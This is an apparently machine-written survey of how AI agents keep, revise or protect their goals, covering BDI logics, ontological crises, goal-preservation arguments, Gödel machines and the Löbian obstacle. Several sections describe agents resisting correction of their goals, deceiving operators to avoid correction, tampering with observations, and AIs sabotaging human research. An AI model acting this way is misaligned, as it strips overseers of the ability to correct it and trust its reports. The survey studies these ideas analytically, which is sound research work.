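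The timing blocks many harmful proofs. Suppose P and ¬P arrive together. The system might infer "P or X" for some unwanted X, but ¬P is gone by the time that sentence appears, so X does not follow. The timing does not block X if the system inferred "P or X" earlier, when it believed only P, and its rules include disjunctive syllogism. The arrival of ¬P then yields X at the same step as the warning, and X has to be withdrawn afterwards.

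Anderson and Perlis build a metacognitive loop on this logic, with stages called note, assess and guide. The agent records what it expects, and a failed expectation becomes a contradiction. For instance, an agent waiting in a restaurant expects to see a friend at noon and does not see her. It compares the anomaly with a list of known types, recognises a missed appointment, and picks a response from a second list, such as a phone call. If nothing matches, it can ask for help, experiment, postpone the task or give up. The loop also monitors its own progress, so a repair that takes too long counts as another anomaly.

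Their clearest experiment used a reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards which actions to take. It moved around an eight-by-eight grid with rewards in two opposite corners. After 10,000 actions, enough to learn a good though not optimal policy, the experimenters abruptly changed the rewards. The three standard learning algorithms they tried all did worse after larger changes. A simple version of the loop, which discarded the whole policy and learned again after three failed expectations, beat the standard learners after large changes. A more elaborate version chose between ignoring the anomaly, exploring more for a while, and learning again from the beginning, and performed best overall.

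The elaborate version did less well after medium-sized changes. This seems to conflict with the paper's broader claim that a learner with the loop always does at least as well as one without it. The time between rewards was a much better warning sign than the average reward per turn. The benefit therefore depends on whether the designers chose the right expectations.

Two further systems are closer to ordinary reasoning. A navigating agent used records of its collisions to retrain its neural network on selected inputs, and it behaved better during training and learned faster. The other system was a dialogue program that handled commands about trains. When a user said "Send the Boston train to New York", rejected the program's choice with "No", and repeated the command, an older program sent the same train again. The improved program detected the apparent contradiction, inferred that it might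 have picked the wrong train, and chose another. A later version, ALFRED, could ask the user what an unknown word such as "Metro" meant and then carry out the command. The paper describes how the navigating agent and the dialogue programs behaved but gives no success rates for them.

In the grid experiment, the learner's aim of collecting reward stayed the same while the squares that gave reward changed, and the loop helped the learner give up a policy that no longer served that aim. The dialogue program likewise corrected its idea of what the user wanted. Neither agent had a chance to revise its aim. The loop could not revise its own procedure either, because the module that decides when to adapt is fixed, though almost everything else in the design can adapt. Anderson and Perlis call the possibility of training that module intriguing and leave it for others.

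## How planners and agents keep or change their goals, from 1990

Anderson and Perlis's grid learner could discard its entire policy and still pursue the same reward because its program kept the two separate. Classical planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, separate the goal from everything else even more strictly.

### A goal outside the model

A classical planner has three separate inputs: a description of the starting state, a list of actions and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the machine can take it, and effects, which hold afterwards. Suppose a robot in a hospital store has to put a batch of vaccine into a fridge:

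- Start: at(robot, bay), at(batch, bay)
- Action carry(x, y): requires that the robot and the batch are at x, and puts both at y
- Goal: at(batch, fridge)

The plan has one step, carry(bay, fridge). When the robot tries it, the fridge is locked. A program that learns action models compares the predicted effect with the observed one and adds the precondition "y is unlocked" to the action. After watching the staff, it also adds an action unlock(y), and the planner finds a new plan with two steps. The goal stays the same because the learning program changes only the list of actions. If that program had concluded that nothing could open the fridge, the planner would have found no plan, but its goal would still have been at(batch, fridge).

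So the machine's axioms about its actions can change any number of times while the goal formula stays the same. This answers the weakest form of the goal claim, which is about formulas. It doesn't refute the practice claim, because the robot's theory contains nothing about the robot's own reasoning.

### When an agent may drop a goal

A planner solves one problem and stops. An agent that acts for days in a changing world also needs to know when to give up. An influential answer came in 1990 from Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, who specified an agent's commitment by the conditions under which it can drop its goals. An agent has a persistent goal p if

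- it wants p to become true at some time and believes that p is not true now, and
- it will not drop this goal before it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.

An intention to do something is, roughly, a persistent goal of having done it knowingly. A weaker form of commitment lets the agent drop the goal if some further condition is met, for example if the hospital cancels its order for the vaccine.

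Both conditions for dropping a persistent goal depend on what the agent believes, so learning can end a goal that nobody has edited. If a faulty sensor leads the robot to believe that the batch is already in the fridge, the robot may drop the goal and leave the batch in the bay. By explosion, an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that the batch is in the fridge and that it will never get there. An agent that believes whatever its theory proves may therefore drop every goal it has.

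Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat beliefs, goals and intentions as three separate attitudes. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention. They represent a possible world as a tree, with one past and a future that branches wherever the agent has a choice. The agent believes a sentence if it is true in all the worlds the agent considers possible. Each of these worlds has a smaller tree containing only the futures the agent wants, and within that a still smaller tree containing only the futures it has committed to bring about. A sentence is a goal if it is true in all the trees of wanted futures, and an intention if it is true in all the trees of futures the agent has committed to.

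Under this construction, an agent need not adopt every believed consequence of a goal as another goal. In Rao and Georgeff's example, someone who believes that having a tooth filled always hurts can intend to have it filled without intending to be in pain. This is possible because she may have further goal and intention trees that belong to no world she considers possible, and in some of these the filling does not hurt. A machine can therefore learn a new law about the side effects of its plans without adopting those side effects as goals.

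*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* distinguishes agents by how firmly they hold their intentions:

- A blindly committed agent drops an intention only when it believes it has achieved it.
- A single-minded agent also drops an intention that it no longer believes achievable.
- An open-minded agent also drops an intention when it no longer has the corresponding goal.

If the fridge burns out and there is no other, the single-minded robot gives up. If the hospital cancels the order and a robot drops the goal, it gives up if it is open-minded but keeps carrying the batch to the fridge if it is single-minded.

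Blind commitment conflicts with learning. Each world that the agent considers possible contains at least one intention tree, and whatever the agent intends is true in all its intention trees. An agent that intends p must therefore believe that p is possible. If it learns that p is impossible, it must drop the intention to remain consistent with this rule, but the blind strategy forbids that. The robot can keep its intention only by refusing to believe the news about the fridge. So a designer who wants a machine to learn freely should not make its intentions unconditional. Many agent programming researchers accept the single-minded strategy as a reasonable standard, though the programming language AgentSpeak lets an agent drop a whole intention when a step of its plan fails.

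### Goals that come and go

Logics of commitment mostly describe how agents drop goals. Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque (2005) noted that researchers had studied goal change much less than belief change, and proposed a method for adding and removing goals. They worked in the situation calculus, a logic in which each term for a situation records the actions that led to it. Their earlier versions had covered only adding goals.

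In Rao and Georgeff's trees, a goal is whatever holds in all the futures the agent wants. To add the goal "the batch is in the fridge by noon", the agent removes every future in which the batch is somewhere else at noon. To withdraw the goal, it must put some futures back, chosen so that its other goals survive. Belief revision raises the same problem when an agent withdraws a sentence that follows from several others.

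In the framework of Shapiro and colleagues, an agent adopts a goal when another agent requests it and stays committed until the same agent cancels the request. What the agent learns doesn't affect the goal, so a robot would keep pursuing a goal it believed impossible. Shapiro and Brewka changed this in *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* (2007). Their agent drops a goal it believes impossible, but may readopt it if it later decides that this belief was mistaken. A false report that the fridge has burned out then delays the robot but need not make it abandon the goal permanently. The robot can only readopt the goal if it still has a record of the request, much as Doyle's truth maintenance system needs its record of reasons.

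Goals can also conflict with each other. If its battery runs low, the robot may be unable to both recharge and deliver the batch by noon. Khan and Lespérance's *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change* makes the less important goal inactive rather than dropping it permanently. The active goals remain consistent with each other and with the agent's knowledge, and an inactive goal can become active again when the conflict ends.

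Goal-driven autonomy goes further by letting an agent give itself goals that nobody requested. Like Anderson and Perlis's metacognitive loop, it starts from a failed expectation, but it responds by forming a new goal. For example, the robot expects the fridge to be at 5 °C but measures 14 °C. It looks for an explanation, settles on a power failure, forms the goal of moving the batch to a reserve fridge, and decides whether this goal takes priority over its current delivery. In 2010 Matthew Molineaux, Matthew Klenk and David Aha tested one such system, ARTUE, in a US Navy training simulation. They compared the complete system with versions that each lacked one component, and found that every component contributed to its performance.

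That experiment measured how well the system coped with surprises, not whether a long series of new goals would stay close to its original purpose. The designers supplied the rules that turned an explanation into a goal. If those rules stay fixed, the agent can be described as having one lasting aim, expressed by the rules, and many temporary ones. De Giacomo and Lespérance (2020), in *Goal Formation through Interaction in the Situation Calculus*, also trace the need to revise goals to external changes, which force the agent to make its goals compatible with the new circumstances, if possible. Neither agent sets out to replace its basic aims.

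### The same formula with a new meaning

A goal can change even if its formula stays the same. Suppose the robot's goal is safe(batch), and it can store the vaccine in a freezer at −20 °C, in a fridge at 5 °C or on a shelf at 20 °C. An axiom connects the word "safe" to these places, and the robot may revise that axiom as it learns.

| The robot's axiom for "safe" | Where the batch satisfies safe(batch) |
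|---|---|
| It is at 8 °C or colder | Freezer or fridge |
| It is between 2 °C and 8 °C | Fridge |
| It has a green label | Anywhere, once the robot has attached a label |

The robot starts with the axiom in the first row and uses the freezer, which is closer. It then learns that freezing ruins this vaccine, adopts the second axiom and uses the fridge. Later it studies the store's records and notices that the staff recorded every batch with a green label as safe, and no others. It adopts the third axiom, and its easiest plan is now to stick a green label on the batch and leave it on the shelf.

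All three theories are consistent, and the goal formula is the same in each. A revision that satisfies the postulates of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson could produce any of them, given suitable observations and a suitable ranking of the old axioms. The second axiom brings the goal closer to what the hospital wants and the third makes it worthless, but this difference depends on the hospital's purpose, which the theory doesn't contain. Freezing the original definition would prevent the robot from adopting either axiom, so it would go on ruining vaccine.

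The problem is harder if the new theory lacks the old terms. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean an agent's model of its environment. His example is an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its theory explains by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum theory in which atoms are not basic objects, or are not mentioned at all, it can no longer use the old definition to decide which states to prefer.

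De Blanc's proposed repair translates the goal between the two models. He assumes that each model has a finite number of hidden states. Each of the agent's actions moves the world from one state to another with certain probabilities, and each state produces sensor readings with certain probabilities. Let U be the utility function on the states of the old model, which gives each state a score. If a map φ sends each new state to an old one, or to a mixture of old ones, then

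new utility of a state = the average of U over the old states that φ assigns to it.

It remains to find φ. De Blanc wants it to depend only on the structure of the models and not on the names of the states, and to be close to an exact match when the models nearly match. He also uses a map ψ in the opposite direction. Let T₀ and T₁ be the tables of transition probabilities for an action in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ the tables of sensor probabilities. The two maps should make these pairs as similar as possible:

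- T₁ and ψT₀φ: translate a new state into the old model, take the action there and translate the result back.
- A₁ and A₀φ: translate a new state into the old model and read the sensor there.
- T₀ and φT₁ψ, and A₀ and A₁ψ: the same comparisons in the other direction.

He measures the differences with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A search program starts from random maps and keeps making small changes that reduce the total difference.

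His test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, φ matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second cell with the old second cell and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third cells. The translated utility was 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end.

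The maps cannot be perfect, because four states can't represent five without loss. Suppose the agent is at the right end of the longer corridor and moves left. It should arrive in the fourth cell, but translating into the old model, moving left there and translating back gives the fourth cell a probability of only 0.715 and the third 0.283. This loss doesn't affect the goal of standing at the end. If the goal had been the third of four cells, the same φ would give the new middle cell a utility of about 0.5 and the fourth cell a utility of 1, which is less obviously what the designer would have wanted.

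A map that respects structure also does not correct a goal. Suppose the vaccine robot's old model contained only the states "cold" and "warm", with "cold" as its goal, and its new model divides "cold" into "frozen" and "chilled". If its thermometer still reports only cold or warm, both new states behave like the old "cold", so a good map sends both to "cold". The translated goal then values a frozen batch as highly as a chilled one. De Blanc's method keeps treating states as equal if the old goal did, even where the designer would have distinguished them had the old model allowed it.

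De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and presents it as a way to open the discussion. It applies only to models with finitely many states and the same sensors and actions, and the computation becomes impractical for large models. Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal entirely in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which exist under every model. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, and the agent may learn to manipulate the readings that stand in for it. But goals are often defined this way in mathematical results about agents that protect their goals.

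### Why an agent would protect its goal

A machine that can edit its own goal might simply have no reason to do so. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently advanced AI system would tend to preserve its goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, illustrate the argument with a machine that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips:

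1. The machine compares actions by the number of paperclips it expects from each.
2. If it replaces its goal, its later self will work for something else.
3. It therefore expects fewer paperclips if it replaces the goal.
4. So it keeps the goal.

The argument does not require the machine to value its goal for its own sake, and it applies equally to a badly chosen goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that a machine with a mistaken goal could have an incentive to deceive its operators so that they do not correct it.

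Critics have mostly attacked a wider thesis, that advanced systems would also seize resources and endanger people. Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall replied that intelligent systems would find cooperation and trade useful and therefore behave ethically. This does not contradict the four steps above, since a machine can trade to make more paperclips. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not test the steps either. They give the agent in their formal model a fixed utility function and prove results about when it will acquire resources.

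Everitt and colleagues formalised the argument about goals and found that it fails for some agents. In their model, an agent repeatedly acts and then receives an observation. One part of each action affects the world, and the other chooses the policy or utility function that the agent will have at the next step. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies future utility by a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, for each step of delay.

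The agents differ in how they calculate the value of an action:

- Hedonistic: expected (u_next + γ × future value under π)
- Ignorant: expected (u_now + γ × future value under π)
- Realistic: expected (u_now + γ × future value under π′)

The present utility function is u_now, and u_next is the one that the action installs. The agent is calculating the value of policy π, while π′ is the policy that the action installs and that will make the next choice. The hedonistic agent judges each stage by the utility function it will have by then. The ignorant agent judges by its present function, but predicts its later actions as if self-modification had no effect on them. The realistic agent also judges by its present function, but correctly predicts which policy will choose its later actions.

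Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose γ is 1/2, so that a constant utility c has a total value of c + c/2 + c/4 + … = 2c, and that serious play earns 0.6 per step by the original function. After the replacement, the program rates all moves equally and plays carelessly, which we can suppose earns 0.1 per step by the original function. The replacement takes effect after the current move, which still earns 0.6.

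| Agent | Value it calculates for keeping its function | Value it calculates for replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 1.2 | 2 | Replace |
| Ignorant | 1.2 | 1.2 | Either |
| Realistic | 1.2 | 0.6 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.7 | Keep |

Everitt and colleagues prove that the hedonistic agent's best choice in every situation is to make every outcome count as perfect, which gives it the highest possible value. The ignorant agent has no reason to exploit or avoid the bug, so it may change itself by accident. If it does, it will earn 0.7 by its original function, although it expected 1.2.

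For the realistic agent, the theorem states that if its first policy is optimal, every later policy that it installs will also choose optimally by the original utility function, in every situation that actually arises. The proof goes step by step through time:

1. Suppose the policy in charge at some time is optimal by the original function.
2. Suppose it installs a successor that would choose a worse action after some possible observation.
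3. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so the expected value of installing this successor is strictly lower than that of installing the original policy.
4. The policy in charge would then not have chosen optimally, which contradicts line 1. So the successor is optimal too, and the argument applies to it in turn.

Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. That also holds for ignorant agents, so the result offers little protection against an agent that breaks ties badly. Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, however the agent breaks ties. Such an agent may still rewrite itself, for instance to run faster, if the new program makes equally good choices.

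The model also has a limitation that resembles the paradoxes but does not affect the theorem. An action chooses the next policy, and a policy is a function that assigns an action to every possible history. If every policy had its own name among the actions, there would be at least as many actions as policies. But Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows that there are always more such functions than actions, so some policies have no name. Everitt and colleagues show that one can always add a name for an optimal policy, which is enough for their theorem.

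### What the theorem takes for granted

Omohundro's argument thus needs an agent that foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its present goal. The theorem adds stronger conditions. The agent must find optimal policies, which no real machine can do in a complicated world, and must know exactly how each action would change its program. Everitt and colleagues suggest relaxing the second condition next, so that an agent would have to learn what its modifications do. The agent's utility function and its beliefs about the next observation also must not depend on whether it has modified itself. The agent therefore needs no built-in penalty for self-modification, but the theorem does not cover a machine that breaks a sensor while rewriting its program.

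Learning alone does not count as self-modification in this model. A standard learning program changes its choices as it gains experience, but a fixed rule determines its next choice from any history. Everitt and colleagues treat that entire rule as the policy, so the theorem applies to a machine that learns about the world for as long as it runs, if it starts with an optimal way of learning. Turing gave a similar answer to the puzzle of how a machine with fixed rules can learn new ones.

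De Blanc's crisis cannot arise in the model either, because the utility function scores histories of actions and observations, and a history's score does not depend on how the agent explains it. A logical machine whose goal is safe(batch) lacks this protection, because its goal applies to the world only through axioms that may change. The theorem also does not prevent an agent from tampering with its observations. The realistic chess program would keep its utility function, but it might alter the chessboard program to make it report a win.

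Keeping the original goal can be a failure. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist designers who want to correct a mistaken utility function. If the designers intend the utility function to change as the agent learns what people want, the agent will prefer to modify itself so that it stops learning this. Suppose the hospital robot now scores frozen and chilled vaccine equally, and a lesson from the pharmacist would make it avoid the freezer in future. The lesson gains nothing under the robot's present utility function and may slow deliveries, so the robot has a reason to avoid it. The robot can keep its goal while learning facts about fridges and doors, because those help it achieve that goal, but its incentives work against learning a better goal. A designer can avoid this by making the original goal refer to what the pharmacist wants, so that her lesson becomes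 information about how to achieve it.

### Would a machine decline to improve itself?

Some authors conclude from the goal-preservation argument that a machine that protects its goal may avoid improving itself if it cannot be sure that an improved successor will share that goal.

The economist Joshua Gans made a version of this case in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), using a model in which stronger agents can take everything from weaker ones. The model starts with a paperclip-making AI that has no power of its own. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires one that specialises in gaining power. That specialist would become stronger than the paperclip AI and use all resources to gain more power, leaving none for paperclips. The paperclip AI therefore leaves the specialist switched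 off, because it can then still make some paperclips. It may still switch on an AI that specialises in research, because that AI has no power and has the same reasons not to create a power seeker.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the successor has a different goal. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, an agent can install a new policy that serves its old utility function, in which case improvement poses no threat to it. Gans discusses two ways his result could fail. First, the paperclip AI might give the specialist the goal of handing over resources for paperclips. He doubts this would work, because the specialist could never be certain it had enough power and might keep resources to gain more. Second, a single AI might improve itself while binding its later self to its original goal. Gans leaves open whether this is possible, but says that if it is, the danger returns.

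The legal scholar Peter Salib tried to reach a similar conclusion without Gans's assumptions. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that current training methods do not let a system pass on its goal reliably. An AI trained to make paperclips may have learned to value bending metal, because bending earned rewards during training. If it trains a better successor with the same reward function, the successor may discover that casting is more efficient and learn to value casting instead. The first AI would then have created a rival for its metal.

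Salib supports this with an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers put the agent in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though half were useless. The experiment shows that training can produce a goal different from the rewarded one, but not that a system can notice this danger in its successor and refuse to train it.

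An AI could avoid new training by making exact copies of itself or running on faster hardware. Salib replies that a goal may refer to the AI that holds it. A machine that wants to bend as much metal as possible itself gains a competitor when it makes a copy with the same kind of goal. He considers such goals likely because training rewards a system for what it does itself. But during training, pursuing "metal that I bend" earns the same reward as pursuing "bent metal", so the reward does not determine which goal the system learns. Salib's own point about the keys and chests is a reason to be less confident than he is. He concedes that faster hardware carries less risk, though he thinks running much faster might also change a system's priorities.

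He then asks in what order an AI would gain three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and passing its goals on to the improved system. He argues that recognising the danger is the easiest and passing on goals the hardest. An AI of roughly human ability would therefore stop improving itself until it could pass on its goals, and progress would level off for a time if the AIs could decide. AIs could also cooperate to prevent improvement, for example by showing each other their code, and might sabotage human research.

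A machine that maximises expected utility weighs the risk of losing its goal against the gain from improving, so the risk alone does not show that it would refuse to improve. Suppose it expects to make 10 paperclips as it is, while an improved successor would make 100 if it kept the goal and none otherwise. Improvement is worth the risk if the probability of keeping the goal is above 10 per cent. If the machine expects to make only one paperclip before its owners replace it, a probability above 1 per cent is enough. Salib takes the threat of replacement as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research, but it is equally a reason for them to improve before being replaced. Neither he nor Gans shows that the probabilities and gains would usually favour refusal.

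The argument also applies to only one of the three types of agent that Everitt and colleagues describe. A hedonistic agent would accept a successor with a different goal as long as the successor was satisfied, and an ignorant agent would not foresee the change. Salib excludes systems that are unaware of their own goals, and warns that people could use them as tools to improve AI. Even a system that would prefer to stay as it is may have no control over whether its developers retrain it.

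Salib claims only that goals are unreadable in current machine learning, where a system's goals are spread over billions of numbers that nobody can yet interpret. A logical machine's goal, by contrast, is a formula that it can read and copy exactly. It still has to check that the formula will mean the same thing in its successor's theory, as the three axioms for "safe" show, and that the successor will reason correctly about how to achieve the goal.

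## Machines that must prove a change is good before making it, 2003 to 2015

A machine can check a proposed successor by requiring a proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a machine that may rewrite any part of its own program, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

### The Gödel machine

The machine is an ordinary computer running a program p. One part of p interacts with the outside world and can be any existing learning program, even a poor one. The other part searches for proofs. The goal is typically to maximize the expected total reward over the machine's remaining life, where a reward is a number that arrives with the inputs.

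The proofs start from axioms stored inside p:

- Hardware: how each instruction changes the contents of memory from one step to the next.
- Rewards and costs: for example, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits read 11.
- Environment: what the designer knows about how inputs respond to outputs, which may be only that the world follows some computable probability law.
- Mathematics: the usual axioms of arithmetic, probability and strings of symbols.
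- Initial state: the contents of memory at the start, including p.
- Utility: the quantity the machine should maximise.

The program contains a complete description of itself. This does not cause an infinite regress, because a program can include instructions for printing its own text.

The searcher tries proof techniques, which are small programs that write proofs. A technique can extend a proof only by calling a few fixed instructions, such as those for adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference. As with the kernel of LCF, a bad technique can waste time but can't insert an invalid step. Another instruction lets the machine learn from observation by reading part of memory and adding a theorem such as "bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at step 7,775,555". Because of the time stamp, the theorem remains true after the bits change. The instruction does not read anything that reading would alter.

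Short techniques get more of the search time than long ones. If the programming language has four instructions, a technique ten instructions long gets a share of 1 in 4¹⁰, or about one millionth. Finding a proof with that technique therefore takes about a million times as long as it would if the machine ran the technique alone. Computer scientists call such a search optimal up to a constant because this factor does not grow with the difficulty of the task, but with a constant that large, the search could take the machine's whole lifetime. To address this, Schmidhuber made the searcher part of p, so the machine can replace it with a faster one once it has proved that the change is worthwhile.

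A rewrite happens in these steps:

1. A proof technique writes a candidate program q and a proof.
2. The machine checks whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem. This theorem states that, at some time t, switching to q has a higher expected utility than continuing with p.
3. If there is enough time left before t, the machine sets a switch and waits until t has passed.
4. The program q takes over. It may overwrite all of p, including the searcher and the axioms.

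Schmidhuber expects small rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones. In his example, a robot has an empty fridge at 8 pm and the shops close at 8.30. It has no time to work out the best route, but it can prove that changing its plans for the evening and leaving at once is better than going hungry.

### What the optimality theorem requires

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite is "globally optimal" in the sense that starting q has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find something else. The proof assumes that the axioms are consistent, and it holds for any utility function that the designer can write as a formula. Continuing with p means continuing the search, so the value of continuing already includes every program that the searcher might find later. A proof that q beats continuing is therefore a proof that q beats waiting for any of them.

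The utility of running q includes the effects of all the changes q will later make, so the machine needs no separate theory for improving how it improves itself. The theorem does not guarantee that q is the best possible program, because the machine can switch to a mediocre q if it would lose more by waiting.

The theorem also requires the axioms to be true, which is a stronger condition than consistency. If a hardware axiom lists an instruction as taking one step when it takes a thousand, the machine may prove that a program using this instruction is faster when it is far slower. An observation that conflicts with the axiom can also make the theory inconsistent, and every q would then pass the test. Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic axioms reduce this danger, since an unexpected observation does not contradict a prediction that gave it a small probability.

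The machine ignores any improvement it cannot prove. For some environments and utility functions it can never prove a target theorem, and with limited time it will also miss proofs that exist. This doesn't worry Schmidhuber, because he thinks humans can't do much either without proof that a change is useful. But that underestimates testing, since engineers regularly adopt programs that have done well in trials without proof that they will keep doing well.

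The machine can change its utility function, like everything else in p, but only if it can prove that the new function is better according to the old one. It could replace a slow formula with a faster equivalent. Like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, it has no reason to adopt an easier goal.

This protection has gaps. If the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever, the machine may delete its proof searcher to save time, and after that further changes no longer require a proof. The usual utility function also counts rewards as they arrive at the input, so the machine, like the realistic chess program, may tamper with its inputs if it can prove that doing so will bring more reward.

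Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine. Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber described a family of possible implementations in 2011. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 shares the name but uses tests instead of proofs.

### The Löbian obstacle

A new difficulty arises if the successor also acts on proofs from the same axioms. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, called it the Löbian obstacle. They wanted an agent that approves building agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, which in turn approve others, so that the design repeats like a pattern of tiles.

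Take a controller that runs a greenhouse. Its theory is T, and its goal G is that the plants survive until harvest. It takes an action a only if T proves Do(a) → G. An engineer offers it a faster version of its program, with the same theory, goal and rule. Let b be the action of installing the new version, and write Do′(c) for "the successor takes action c". To install it, the controller must prove Do(b) → G. The natural proof runs as follows:

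1. Do(b) → for some c, Do′(c). Once installed, the successor will act.
2. For every c, Do′(c) → □(Do′(c) → G). The successor acts only on proofs in T, which the controller can see from its code.
3. Do(b) → for some c, both Do′(c) and □(Do′(c) → G). This follows from lines 1 and 2.
4. For every c, □(Do′(c) → G) → (Do′(c) → G). Whatever T proves about the successor's actions and G is true.
5. Do(b) → G, from lines 3 and 4.

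Line 4 consists of instances of T's own reflection schema. By Löb's theorem, a consistent T can prove the instance for an action c only if it proves Do′(c) → G. To prove line 4 for every c, the controller would need to prove in advance that the plants survive whatever the successor does, including running the heating at full power all summer. If T's axioms are true and some available action would kill the plants, no such proof exists unless T proves that the successor won't take that action.

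The controller could avoid this by simulating the successor to find the one action it would take, then checking that action. But then the controller would have done all the successor's work, and a cleverer successor would be of no use to it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require that a controller be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what it will do. They call this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge.

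### A chain of weaker theories

Löb's theorem prevents a consistent theory from proving its own reflection schema, but a stronger theory can prove the schema for a weaker one. Let T(0) be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. For each n, let T(n+1) be T(n) together with every axiom of the form

for every number k, if T(n) proves φ(k), then φ(k).

These theories are all consistent if, in addition to the axioms of ZFC, a certain kind of very large set exists. A parent that uses T(n+1) can prove line 4 for a successor that uses T(n), so it can approve that successor.

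Suppose the greenhouse controller starts with T(7) on a Monday and installs a new version every night:

1. On Monday night the controller uses T(7) to approve a successor with T(6).
2. On Tuesday night that successor approves one with T(5).
3. The following nights bring T(4), T(3), T(2) and T(1).
4. On Sunday night the version with T(1) approves one with T(0).
5. On the second Monday the controller uses T(0), which is plain ZFC, and it can't approve a successor that also uses ZFC.

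The controller has made seven rewrites and can make no more by this argument. Starting from T(1000) would only postpone the end. The controller could also start from T(ω), which combines all the finite stages, but it would then have to choose some T(n) for its successor, and n would decrease with each rewrite as before. Larger ordinals don't help, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

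Each rewrite also weakens the machine's mathematics. T(7) proves that T(6) is consistent, but T(6) does not. The loss can affect statements that aren't about proofs. In a game that Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris invented, a player cuts the heads off a hydra shaped like a tree, and the hydra grows new branches according to a fixed rule. For each height, Peano arithmetic proves that the player always beats hydras of that height, but it does not prove the general law for all heights. It can prove the law if we add the reflection schema with variables, as the chain does.

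### The Gödel machine under the same test

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, found that the Gödel machine faces this obstacle too. They reached this conclusion by comparing it with an agent they designed. The agent has a default action for each observation, called the fallback. A suggester, which is a clever program that the designer does not fully trust, proposes an action together with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. A verifier checks the proof, and if it fails, the agent takes the fallback, which might be to do nothing.

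If a Gödel machine doesn't switch to a new program, it continues as a Gödel machine. The obstacle therefore affects both sides of the theorem it must prove, that switching is better than continuing. To show that a successor acting on proofs will do well, the machine has to show that those proofs lead to true conclusions. It also has to put an upper limit on the value of continuing. But it can't prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the verifier could accept any program, and the suggester might happen to propose the best one. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that the candidate is better than continuing.

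Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the verifier cannot prove any action strictly better than the fallback. This is slightly too strong, as one of Schmidhuber's examples shows. A machine begins with a long set-up phase that earns no reward, in a world where pressing a lever gives the highest possible reward at every step. Even if the machine found the best program by luck a moment later, it would have lost the reward for that moment. It can therefore prove from its axioms that it is better to stop the set-up and press the lever now, and the new program doesn't need to act on proofs. The obstacle remains for candidates that are good but might not be the best, and for successors that go on reasoning, which are the usual cases in self-improvement.

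### A trust axiom that proves too much

The most direct way to remove the obstacle is to add the missing assumption. Fallenstein and Soares first consider a theory T with the axiom that whatever the successor's theory T′ proves is true, for every formula φ(n) and every number n. For their agent, the argument for installing a successor then works:

1. The successor either has a proof in T′ that its action is at least as good as its fallback, or takes the fallback.
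2. If T′ proves that the action is at least as good, then it is. This is the trust axiom.
3. So the successor's action is at least as good as its fallback in either case.
4. Installing the successor and having it take its fallback is at least as good as the parent's own fallback. This is an assumption about the environment.
5. So installing the successor is at least as good as the parent's fallback.

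An agent that wants to leave most of its design alone would naturally give its successor the same theory, T′ = T. This requires a theory with a trust axiom about itself. The diagonal lemma makes it possible to write down such a theory, but by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent. It therefore proves, among other things, that every possible action of the successor is at least as good as the fallback, which would make the fallback the worst policy.

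The procrastination paradox shows the same fault without any mention of Gödel. An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same program. Its fallback is to press. It reasons:

1. Suppose I do nothing now. At the next step I will either press the button or have a proof that doing nothing is at least as good as pressing.
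2. If I press it then, the button gets pressed.
3. If I have a proof, its conclusion is true, because I trust my later reasoning. So the button will still get pressed at some time.
4. Either way the button gets pressed, so doing nothing now is as good as pressing.

The agent does nothing, and at every later step it goes through the same reasoning and again does nothing. Nobody ever presses the button, although at every step the agent has a proof that somebody will. The fault is in line 3. The agent's reasoning at each step relies on its reasoning at the next, so it always leaves the press to a later step.

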